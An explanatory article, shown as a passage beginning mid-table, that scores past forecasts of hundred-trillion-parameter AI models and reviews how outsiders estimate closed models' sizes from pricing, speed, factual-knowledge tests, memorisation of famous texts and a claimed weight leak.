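| Semafor | March 2023 | 1 trillion | One sentence with no source attached | Weak |
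| Hotz | June 2023 | 1.76 trillion | Hearsay, which Chintala had perhaps also heard | Weak to moderate |
| Patel and Wong | July 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unnamed sources, with a detailed and plausible design | Moderate |
| Huang | March 2024 | 1.8 trillion | OpenAI's chip supplier, without naming GPT-4 | Moderate to strong |
| Fan | March 2024 | 1.8 trillion | Nvidia researcher, naming GPT-4 | Moderate to strong |

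The last three rows may not be independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure when Windows Report wrote about it. Huang may also have been talking about a newer model than the GPT-4 of March 2023. Roughly 1.8 trillion total parameters is still clearly the best estimate, but the number of experts is less certain.

The rumour was about 55 times too high if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, and 100 times too high if Semafor's figure is right. It implied that GPT-4 would be 570 times the size of GPT-3, when it was probably about ten times the size.

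Altman's forecast of a model not much larger than GPT-3 was also off if he meant total parameters, but it looks much more accurate if he meant active ones. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each total 222 billion, plus whatever other parameters every token uses, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. It is unclear from the meetup notes which count he meant.

### What could a careful reader have worked out in 2021?

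Based on numbers that OpenAI had already published, training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 600 trillion FLOP per token. Training it on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would therefore take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 570 times as much as GPT-3 needed.

Selene, one of Nvidia's own supercomputers, had about 4,500 chips in 2021, according to Huang. If each chip had performed 150 trillion useful FLOP per second, a good rate at the time, Selene would have needed more than eight years for this run.

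Even that figure assumes very little training data, only 0.003 tokens per parameter, about as few as Alibaba's M6-10T had. Keeping GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters would take 570 times as much text as GPT-3 used and raise the total compute to about 10^29 FLOP, or nearly 5,000 years on Selene.

Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years and that this had taken more than 1,000 times as much computation. That pace helps to explain why the rumour seemed believable, since going from GPT-3 to 100 trillion parameters would have taken a little under two years. Anyone who extrapolated the growth in size would have expected such a model in 2022, but the computation required was about to make that growth unaffordable.

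A mixture of experts could have avoided the problem. If a model with 100 trillion parameters had used only 200 billion of them for each token, training it would have taken little more compute than training GPT-3 on the same text, although storing it would still have been very hard. So the arithmetic didn't rule out every GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters, but it did rule out the one most people probably imagined from the two circles, a GPT-3 made 570 times larger, properly trained and ready within a year or two.

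## How did dated forecasts of such models turn out?

Most forecasts that gave both a size and a date have been wrong, at least if they meant a fully trained model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expected models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. The British chip company Graphcore promised a computer for models of up to 500 trillion parameters by 2024. Neither the models nor the computer arrived on time. But a Metaculus question about a 100-trillion-parameter model resolved Yes in March 2022, nearly four years before its deadline, so the forecasters who had put the chance at 90% scored almost perfectly.

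### Nvidia's forecast for 2023

On 12 April 2021, at Nvidia's GTC developer conference, Huang forecast multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 and "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023", according to Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021). He said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and compared the projected size, very loosely, with the brain's 125 trillion synapses.

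The slides from the talk (NVIDIA, 2021) show where the doubling time came from. A chart runs from ELMo, a 2018 language model with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Parameter counts doubled nearly eleven times in about 27 months, so Huang's pace is right for those models. Continuing at that pace from GPT-3 gives 100 trillion parameters in about April 2022, somewhat earlier than Huang's "by 2023".

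But growth already seemed to be falling behind that line when he spoke. GPT-3 was almost a year old and still the last model on the chart. At a doubling every two and a half months, the largest model should have had more than 3 trillion parameters by then.

The prices in the same talk were another reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said that a model with a trillion parameters would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer, so "lots of DGX SuperPODs will be needed around the world". A SuperPOD is a large computer system that Nvidia was selling for up to $60 million, and Selene consists of four of them. Training a dense model 100 times larger in the same time would take 100 Selenes, or 400 SuperPODs, even with no extra training text. At $60 million each, they would cost about $24 billion, far more than anyone was spending on a training run in 2021. Nvidia also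 stood to gain if customers believed the forecast, because it sold the machines they would need.

Huang's nearer forecast, of multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022, was fairly accurate, because Alibaba ran M6-10T in 2021. The forecast of 100 trillion parameters was much too high. The largest language model known to have been ready in 2023 was probably GPT-4, with about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly 1/55 of the forecast.

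BaGuaLu, the Chinese supercomputer test with 174 trillion parameters, fulfils Huang's forecast only on a generous reading. He said only that he expected to "see" such models, but he was talking about successors to GPT-3, which he praised for summarising documents and writing code. Nobody has shown that BaGuaLu's largest model could do either.

### Graphcore's 500-trillion-parameter computer

On 3 March 2022, Toon and Knowles wrote in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer* that their company "will deliver by 2024" a machine supporting models of 500 trillion parameters. They called it the Good computer, after Jack Good, who described an ultra-intelligent machine in a 1965 paper. They expected it to cost about $120 million and have up to 4 petabytes of memory.

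Simon Knowles, Graphcore's chief technology officer, said in AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, ‘Good’ Computer* (2022) that the machine would contain 8,192 chips of a generation that Graphcore had yet to build. The company planned to sell it to several customers. Knowles reasoned that the brain has hundreds of trillions of synaptic weights and the largest models had about a trillion, so a machine that clearly exceeded the brain would need 100 to 1,000 times as many. As with Cerebras, the target was based on the brain rather than on any model that a customer wanted to train.

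The 500 trillion figure was the model size the machine was meant to support, and it was optimistic. Four petabytes of memory is 8 bytes per parameter for a model that large, but Dash and colleagues put the minimum for training at 14, which would have limited the machine to about 286 trillion parameters. Toon and Knowles promised a little over 10 billion billion FLOP per second, and a dense model of 500 trillion parameters needs about 3,000 trillion FLOP per training token. Even at full theoretical speed, the machine would have taken almost three years to train such a model on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. A mixture of experts of the same size would have trained much faster but needed no less memory.

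Graphcore didn't deliver the Good computer. When the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024, Harold (2024) reported in *SoftBank buys Graphcore* that, according to his sources, the computer was "far from ready". Graphcore had sold $2.7 million worth of products in 2022 and made a pre-tax loss of $205 million. A single Good computer would have brought in 44 times that year's sales, so the company badly needed customers to believe in models of this size.

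Turing Post adds that the British government invested in AI supercomputers but didn't back Graphcore's. Its July 2026 update still lists Bow, the chip Graphcore launched on the same day as its promise, as the company's latest. Graphcore's failure is better evidence about its finances than about the demand for huge models. The forecast is still easy to score, because the company named its own product and a year, and didn't deliver the product by then.

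### Huawei's forecast for 2028

On 17 September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei presented Peerium, a design meant to make up to a million AI chips work as one computer. Huawei said that machines built this way could train models with up to 40 trillion parameters. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of its chip design arm, told the Associated Press that China would have six or seven leading AI labs over the next two years, all aiming to train language models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, according to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work*. He added that the labs would need infrastructure on this scale, which Huawei is selling.

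The deadline for this forecast is September 2028. A model would need 3.6 times as many parameters as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, to reach the bottom of Liao's range, and 14 times as many to reach the top. His wording makes the forecast hard to disprove, because a lab can aim for 10 trillion parameters and never get there. A fairer test would be whether several Chinese labs have finished models of that size by the deadline. Outsiders could easily check this for any lab that publishes its weights.

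The company forecast no more than 40 trillion parameters, even though it had a strong incentive to predict large models. Huang allowed roughly the same amount of time for models to reach 100 trillion, and he started from GPT-3, which had a sixteenth of Kimi K3's parameters.

### The question that resolved Yes

Unlike chip makers, users of forecasting sites mostly have nothing to sell, and sites such as Metaculus keep a record of their accuracy. Matthew_Barnett (2020), in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, put the question to Metaculus users on 22 February 2020, three months before GPT-3 came out. The largest pre-GPT-3 model on Nvidia's chart has 17.2 billion parameters, so he was asking about a model nearly 6,000 times larger. The combined forecast of 203 people was 90%, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 28 March 2022.

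Nobody had announced a trained language model of that size. The resolution was probably based on Persia or BaGuaLu. Persia's test had been public since 2021, while the BaGuaLu team presented its work in April 2022, just after the resolution, although other people may have seen the paper earlier. Both were capacity demonstrations, so it matters little which one it was. Cerebras is less likely because it hadn't trained its model at all.

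The resolution is defensible on a literal reading of the question's title. A recommender is a deep learning model, and Persia's engineers did run training steps on theirs. The title doesn't mention usefulness or a minimum amount of training. But someone who sees "Resolved Yes" next to that title will probably conclude that a much larger model like GPT-3 exists, and no such model is known.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, argued about the same problem. The title of one market, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025*, did not require anyone to train the model. One user argued that a model exists as soon as somebody has set its starting values. Another pointed out that making a bad model of that size should be easy for anyone with enough storage.

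A third asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, into one mixture of experts and train the result a little. The answer was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies would come to 98 trillion. One trader still bet against it, reasoning that the model was too big for anyone to build as a joke and unlikely to make business sense.

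Engineers had already run two systems that fit the loose definition of a hundred-trillion-parameter model. Yet a user on Manifold, where traders were betting on whether such a model would exist by the end of 2025, cited M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters, as the public record. Trades in 2023 and 2024 lowered the probability to 28%, and by December 2025 it was 6%. Metaculus had earlier declared that somebody had trained such a model, so Manifold's traders were evidently using a stricter definition.

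### Two scores for the same forecast

The Brier score shows how much the definition matters. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For the Metaculus forecast of 90%, the two readings give:

- Lookup tables and test runs count, so the outcome is Yes: (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01
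- Only a fully trained general-purpose model counts, so the outcome is No: (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81

The first score is excellent and the second is terrible, even though both rate the same number about the same period. The second score depends on the assumption that no company had secretly finished such a model by the end of 2025, which seems safe.

Manifold's 28% gives the opposite result, scoring (0.28 − 1)² = 0.52 on the loose reading and (0.28 − 0)² = 0.08 on the strict one. Which group of forecasters looks far better therefore depends on the definition chosen.

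The Metaculus forecasters don't deserve blame for the 0.81, because they correctly predicted how Metaculus would resolve the question. With stricter rules they would presumably have given a lower number. The 0.01 may slightly overstate their skill, though. If the 90% dates from shortly before the resolution, some of them had probably already heard of Persia. The strict score matters to people who want to use the forecast, because anyone who took the 90% as the chance of a GPT-3 with 100 trillion parameters and planned around it would have been badly misled.

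| Forecast | Made | Deadline | If tables and test runs count | If only a fully trained general-purpose model counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: more than 100 trillion | April 2021 | 2023 | Right | Wrong |
| Toon and Knowles: a machine for 500 trillion | March 2022 | 2024 | Wrong, no machine | Wrong, no machine |
| Matthew_Barnett's Metaculus question: 90% | By March 2022 | End of 2025 | Yes, Brier score 0.01 | No, Brier score 0.81 |
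| Manifold: 28% | 2023–2024 | End of 2025 | Yes, Brier score 0.52 | No, Brier score 0.08 |
| Metaculus, dense models only: 15% | November 2025 | End of 2025 | No, Brier score 0.02 | No, Brier score 0.02 |
| Liao: Chinese labs aim at 10 to 40 trillion | September 2026 | September 2028 | Open | Open |

The dense-only question in the table, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters…*, opened in January 2023, ten months after the earlier question resolved Yes. The restriction to dense models excludes Persia's embedding tables and BaGuaLu's mixture-of-experts model. About 30 people forecast, far fewer than on the earlier question. Their forecast fell from 28% in mid-2025 to 15% that November, when the site listed the question beside Matthew_Barnett's.

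No dense model of that size is known from before the deadline, so the answer should be No. A 15% probability was still high for a model that somebody would have had to finish within weeks. Few people took part, so some of the forecasts were probably out of date.

"Dense" is also an imperfect filter. It would exclude a fully trained mixture of experts with 100 trillion parameters, which is what many people are waiting for, but might let in a dense model trained for only ten steps, as in the Frontier test, depending on how strictly Metaculus read "trained". A question that required a published test score would address the problem more directly.

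### A thousand trillion before 2030?

Metaculus users have also forecast the size of the largest machine learning model trained before 2030. At the end of 2024 their median was about 2,080 trillion parameters, according to Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained*. The middle half of the forecast ran from 370 trillion to 15,800 trillion. By November 2025 the median had dropped to 1,010 trillion, and the middle half ran from 190 trillion to 7,010 trillion. The number of forecasters had only risen from 50 to 51, so most of the drop must have come from people revising their earlier answers.

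The lower end of that range, 190 trillion, is nearly twice 100 trillion, so these forecasters appear to give a hundred-trillion-parameter model a better than 75% chance before 2030. The dense-only question stood at 15% for the end of 2025. The four extra years can explain some of that gap, but the difference in definition probably explains a lot of it too. If BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter model counts as trained, the record has been at least that size since 2022. The lower end of the range is just above it, about where one would expect it if many forecasters treated BaGuaLu as the minimum.

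How bold the median is also depends on the definition. Starting from BaGuaLu, the record has to grow about sixfold to reach 1,010 trillion. That seems plausible, since another supercomputer team could do it with a short test on a machine with enough memory. Starting from Kimi K3, the record has to grow 360-fold in about three years, and the new model has to be fully trained. That would mean doubling every four to five months, which is slower than the pace Huang described in 2021 but still very fast. People who quote this median as a forecast for chatbots are almost certainly reading too much into it.

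### Forecasts that nobody can score

Clear definitions don't help if the developer keeps the size secret. RyanBeck (2022) opened the Metaculus question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* on 29 December 2022, when the picture of the two circles was spreading. The 70 forecasters' final estimate was 1.765 trillion parameters, almost exactly the 1.76 trillion that George Hotz had given in June 2023. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in January 2025 because OpenAI had never published a number. The forecast was probably very close, but it tells us little about the forecasters' foresight, because anyone could enter the leaked figure.

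A small poll avoids that problem because people voted before the leaks. At the start of January 2023, wjfox polled users of the FutureTimeline forum in *How many parameters will GPT-4 have?*, which mentioned both the view that GPT-4 would be hardly larger than GPT-3 and the rumour of 100 trillion. Of 14 voters, eight chose 175 billion to 1 trillion, six chose 1 to 10 trillion, and nobody chose anything higher. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, six voters picked the right range and eight were too low, but all were much closer than the rumour. One user's gut feeling was "just above 1 trillion", or maybe 1.5 or 2 trillion.

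Fourteen volunteers on a forum prove very little, but their answers show that some AI enthusiasts had heard the rumour in January 2023 and did not believe it. One argued that adding parameters is practical only up to a point, while admitting to knowing nothing about AI. Another guessed at most 1 trillion parameters for a dense model and just possibly well over 10 trillion for a mixture of experts, which would be weaker for its size.

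The 100 trillion figure rumoured for GPT-4 resurfaced with GPT-5. In April 2025 the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 have over 100 trillion parameters?* stood at 15%, with only 14 traders. This probably overstates what people believed. The rules require confirmation from OpenAI or Microsoft, from their executives or from staff who worked on the model, and the market can stay open until 2030. A trader who was certain that the answer was No could have bet 85 units of play money to receive 100, a profit of about 18%, but might have had to wait almost five years. Many people wouldn't make that bet, so the price stays too high.

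OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, yet Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?*, which has the same rules, was still open in May 2026. Traders put the chance at 93%, but even a good estimate from an outsider can't settle the bet.

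## How large are today's largest models, and how can outsiders tell?

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest model whose parameters outsiders can count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders estimate them from what the companies charge, how fast the models run and how well they answer factual questions. The most detailed estimates put the leading closed models of mid-2026 at very roughly 1 to 5 trillion parameters. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but 100 trillion is far outside the range.

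### The largest open models

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by the 27th, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot AI calls it the first open model in the 3-trillion class. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists earlier open models, the largest of which are DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and K3's predecessors Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with about 1 trillion each. Some reports put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters and others at 3.5 trillion. At the higher figure it would be larger than K3, but a model with 100 trillion parameters would still be about 29 times as large.

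The order changes if one counts active parameters. K3 uses 104 billion for each token. Hermes 3, a dense model that Nous Research built on Meta's Llama 3.1, uses all of its 405 billion, nearly four times as many. No dense model compared in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) is larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has almost the same total as Hermes 3 but only 17 billion active parameters. If the ratio of active to total parameters varies as much among closed models, a good estimate of one count is little help in estimating the other.

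### Estimating size from price and speed

Inference means running a trained model, and inference economics means working out a model's size from the price and speed at which a company sells it. Like Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4, it relies on the limit set by the time chips need to read the active parameters from memory.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used price and speed to judge the size of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user, compared with about 55 at most for GPT-4 Turbo. These differences suggest that GPT-4o was almost certainly a smaller model.

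A rough calculation shows how one gets from there to a number. Take a server with eight H200s, the Nvidia chip that Erdil assumed:

1. Each chip can read at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so the server can read 38.4 trillion.
2. At 100 tokens per second, that leaves 384 billion bytes per token. At 150 tokens per second, it leaves 256 billion.
3. With one byte per parameter, the model can therefore have at most about 256 to 384 billion active parameters. The real limit is lower, because the chips also spend time passing data to each other.
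4. At Erdil's assumed cost of $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, it has to produce about 670 tokens per second to break even, so it must serve about seven users at once at 100 tokens per second each. Serving more users makes each token cheaper but slows everyone down.

Erdil used a more detailed model of this trade-off to estimate how fast and how cheaply OpenAI could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. A version about an eighth of the size best matched GPT-4o, which implies around 200 billion parameters, though Erdil warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The same reasoning gave about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens.

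A simpler rule gives a similar answer for GPT-4o. Epoch AI later found that the speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model four times larger runs half as fast. GPT-4o was about 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which would make it 3 to 7 times smaller. This is only a rough check because it assumes that both models are dense and run on the same chips.

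The factor of two probably understates the uncertainty about total parameters. Erdil's shrunken models kept GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters, which was probably about one to eight. An eighth of the 222 billion parameters in GPT-4's two active experts is 28 billion. If GPT-4o had that many active parameters but K3's ratio, it would have had about 750 billion parameters in total.

Prices also include a profit margin that outsiders don't know. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of running a model. For instance, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accept inputs of similar length, but OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Speed is better evidence than price, but it also depends on the chips, how precisely the company stores the parameters and how many users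 share a server.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to avoid these problems by testing which facts a model has stored. A model that has learned arithmetic can add numbers it wasn't trained on, but it can't work out that Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. It has to store that fact in its parameters.

This sets a minimum for the model's size. Picking one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits, and experiments that Li cites suggest that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that stored a billion such dates would hold 9 billion bits, so it would need at least 2 to 5 billion parameters. It could have many more, because it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning, and some of its capacity may be unused.

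Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven difficulty levels. The easiest questions ask for facts like the capital of Norway. One of the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). About a quarter of the 1,400 ask for a computer scientist's research field, plus one paper, system, employer or co-author to show that the model isn't guessing.

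Li gave the test to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. Li's slope and published estimates imply this line:

score ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the estimated base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each extra percentage point on the test raises the estimate by about 16%.

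The fit is good for such a simple formula. Model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Li also left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were much worse, such as 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

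Older and newer models also fall on nearly the same line, which the method requires. At a fixed size, scores on Li's questions rose by about 0.1 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points per month, because developers found ways to get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters.

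These are some of Li's estimates for closed models:

| Model | Score | Estimated size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
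| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Each interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. The intervals are too narrow at the top of the table, because the only models with a trillion parameters or more used to fit the line are DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 models. The table leaves out GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos, whose sizes are so far only rumoured.

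The method's biggest weakness is that Li's scoring counts a refusal the same as ignorance, while developers increasingly train models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure. The method estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has a seventh as many parameters as Opus 4.6, which is very unlikely for Anthropic's newer flagship. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level and scored 51.1% overall, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored 72.6%. On Li's line, that gap in scores corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size, most of which probably reflects the refusals. Li therefore treats the estimates for such models as minimums.

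Guessing, by contrast, raises the size estimate. Wrong answers lost no points, and when GPT-4.1 didn't know something, it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing at least 98% of the time. Some guesses will have been right, and naming only a researcher's correct field earned half a point. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 was estimated to be larger than GPT-5.4.

### How the estimates changed

Li's first version, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 41 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found two problems. Li had subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score on a level to zero, although Li wrote that it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so flattened the line relating score to model size.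 As a result, a high score implied a much larger model. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, such as questions about researchers who share a name with someone else.

Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC claimed only that the estimate depended too much on scoring choices, not that 1.5 trillion was correct.

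Li largely agreed. He or she replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and accepted that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li also published estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 163 trillion under one rule when only the questions from Wikidata, a public database, were counted.

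That last number is almost certainly an artefact. Li had used Gemini 3.1 Pro itself to decide which questions belonged at the sixth level, so it was bound to do well there. But somebody could easily have turned the number into a headline about a hundred-trillion-parameter model, and unlike the GPT-4 rumour, that headline would have been based on a regression.

The revised paper drops 89 faulty questions, leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the table and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers. These are improvements, but within a few months the estimate for GPT-5.5 has gone from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion and then to 4.7 trillion, with no new information about the model, so the table is useful for little beyond orders of magnitude.

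### Estimating size from famous texts

Nikolić tested how well models could continue 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, that appear many times in practically every model's training data. Nikolić cut fragments of 4 to 24 words from random places in each text and asked for the next word, using five prompts. An answer counted as correct if any of the five prompts produced the right word. Including four obscure texts added for comparison, the test used 123,000 prompts per model.

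A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, condenses the results into a single score, z, for each model. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

parameters in billions ≈ 41 × e^(0.62z)

The fit was even better than Li's, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two.

It is less obvious why this works. The 37 texts contain a few million words. At about ten bits per word, a model with a few tens of millions of parameters could store them, so the storage limit that supports Li's method doesn't apply. Larger models evidently learn more from the same number of passes over the same text, but that is an observed pattern, not a hard limit.

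The curve also underestimates the size of mixtures of experts, because of their inactive parameters. Nikolić therefore gives only a lower bound for these, and for closed models, which may be mixtures too. The bound is either half the size that the curve predicts or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is higher.

For 16 open mixtures of experts, the bound was always below the true size, often far below, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. Of two models with a trillion parameters each, Kimi K2.5 had a bound of 405 billion and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro had one of 111 billion. Nikolić found no reliable way to estimate the true size from the bound.

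Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest bound, 433 billion parameters. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got 111 billion. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger and improved them in other ways. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because MiMo-V2-Pro and three other open models also got 111 billion, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion. The three OpenAI models could differ in size by at least as much.

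### Why do the two tests disagree by a factor of ten?

Nikolić points out that Li's method gave 137 billion parameters for one of OpenAI's small "mini" models, against a lower bound of 12 billion. Several larger models show similar gaps:

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 405 billion | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 433 billion | 3.7 |
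| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion | 217 billion | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion | 20 |

The two papers' figures for GPT-5.4 are mostly compatible, because Li estimates the actual size while Nikolić gives a lower bound. Nikolić's bound for MiMo-V2-Pro was about a ninth of its actual size, so a tenfold gap for GPT-5.4 is about what we might see if Li's estimate were exactly right. The open models that got a bound of 111 billion had up to a trillion parameters, and Li's interval for GPT-5.4 starts at 334 billion. A size between 400 billion and a few trillion would fit both papers.

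Nikolić's and Li's rankings of the models are harder to reconcile. Nikolić's bound for Opus 4.6 is four times the bound for GPT-4.1, but Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is larger. They also disagree about whether Anthropic's small Haiku model grew between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's score falls from 54.3% to 47.1%.

Training after the main stage could explain both conflicts. Anthropic's newer models refuse more questions, which lowers their scores in Li's test but shouldn't matter much when the task is to supply the next word. OpenAI might have discouraged its models from reciting books, perhaps for copyright reasons, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Nikolić acknowledges that such training would make a model look smaller. The models' design matters too, because Nikolić's test probably responds more to active parameters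 and Li's more to total ones. In Li's data on mixtures of experts, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the difference is much smaller when comparing prediction errors, 1.5-fold against 1.7-fold in the first version.

### Could these methods recognise a hundred-trillion-parameter model?

Li's test in its present form couldn't measure a model with 100 trillion parameters. The line relating score to size reaches 100% at about 59 trillion parameters, and a model with 100 trillion would have to score 104%. In practice, scores would level off earlier, because few questions would be left that the model couldn't answer. A score of 97% would suggest a model much larger than any known one, but it wouldn't show whether the model had 40 trillion parameters or 400 trillion.

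Harder questions would help, since the best models still answer only 22 to 28% of those at the top level. But calibrating the line also requires open models of known size, and the largest of these has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a useful next test because it is larger than any model Li used, and the line predicts that it will score about 79%. If K3 scores much higher or lower, the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 will need to change.

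A model with 100 trillion parameters might also look small, because it can only store facts that were in its training data. If its developers trained it on the same text as a model with 5 trillion, much of the extra capacity could remain unused. A minimum estimate of its size could then be correct but far below the true number.

Nikolić's test is even less suited to the job. The comparison with dense models can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because there is no larger dense model to compare with. On the fitted curve, the known models have z scores between about −2.6 and 3.7, and a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need a score of 12.6. That score may be impossible to reach, because no model can get more than 100% of the words right.

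Price and speed might reveal more about a model's size. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 scaled up to about 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens and produce 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is 50 times what OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4, a difference customers would notice. But newer chips would lower the price, and a mixture-of-experts model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token could be much cheaper. A company could also keep the model private and use it to train smaller ones, so outsiders couldn't test it.

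So these methods can provide evidence against a claim that a particular product has 100 trillion parameters, but they can't confirm it. GPT-5.5 Pro has the highest estimate in Li's table, and the upper end of its interval is 17 trillion.

### Testing a leak: the numbat upload

If a copy of a closed model leaked, outsiders could count its parameters instead of estimating them. In November 2026 an anonymous user posted a supposed leak on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to burner22, in *numbat*, the files are a snapshot of an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. That would be five times the size of K3 and a seventh of 100 trillion.

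The total file size fits the claim. The 772 files total 7.72 trillion bytes, or 4.4 bits per claimed parameter. burner22 says the weights are in NVFP4, a compressed format from Nvidia that uses 4 bits for each parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, or 4.5 bits per parameter on average. At that rate the files would hold 13.7 trillion parameters, close to the claimed "about 14 trillion".

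Hugging Face's page lists the model with only 6.8 trillion parameters, probably because the site counts bytes. Each byte holds two 4-bit numbers, so counting bytes gives about half the actual number of parameters. The site has made a similar mistake before. It listed Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, as having 171 billion, as Ujjwal-Tyagi noted in *Model parameters confusion*.

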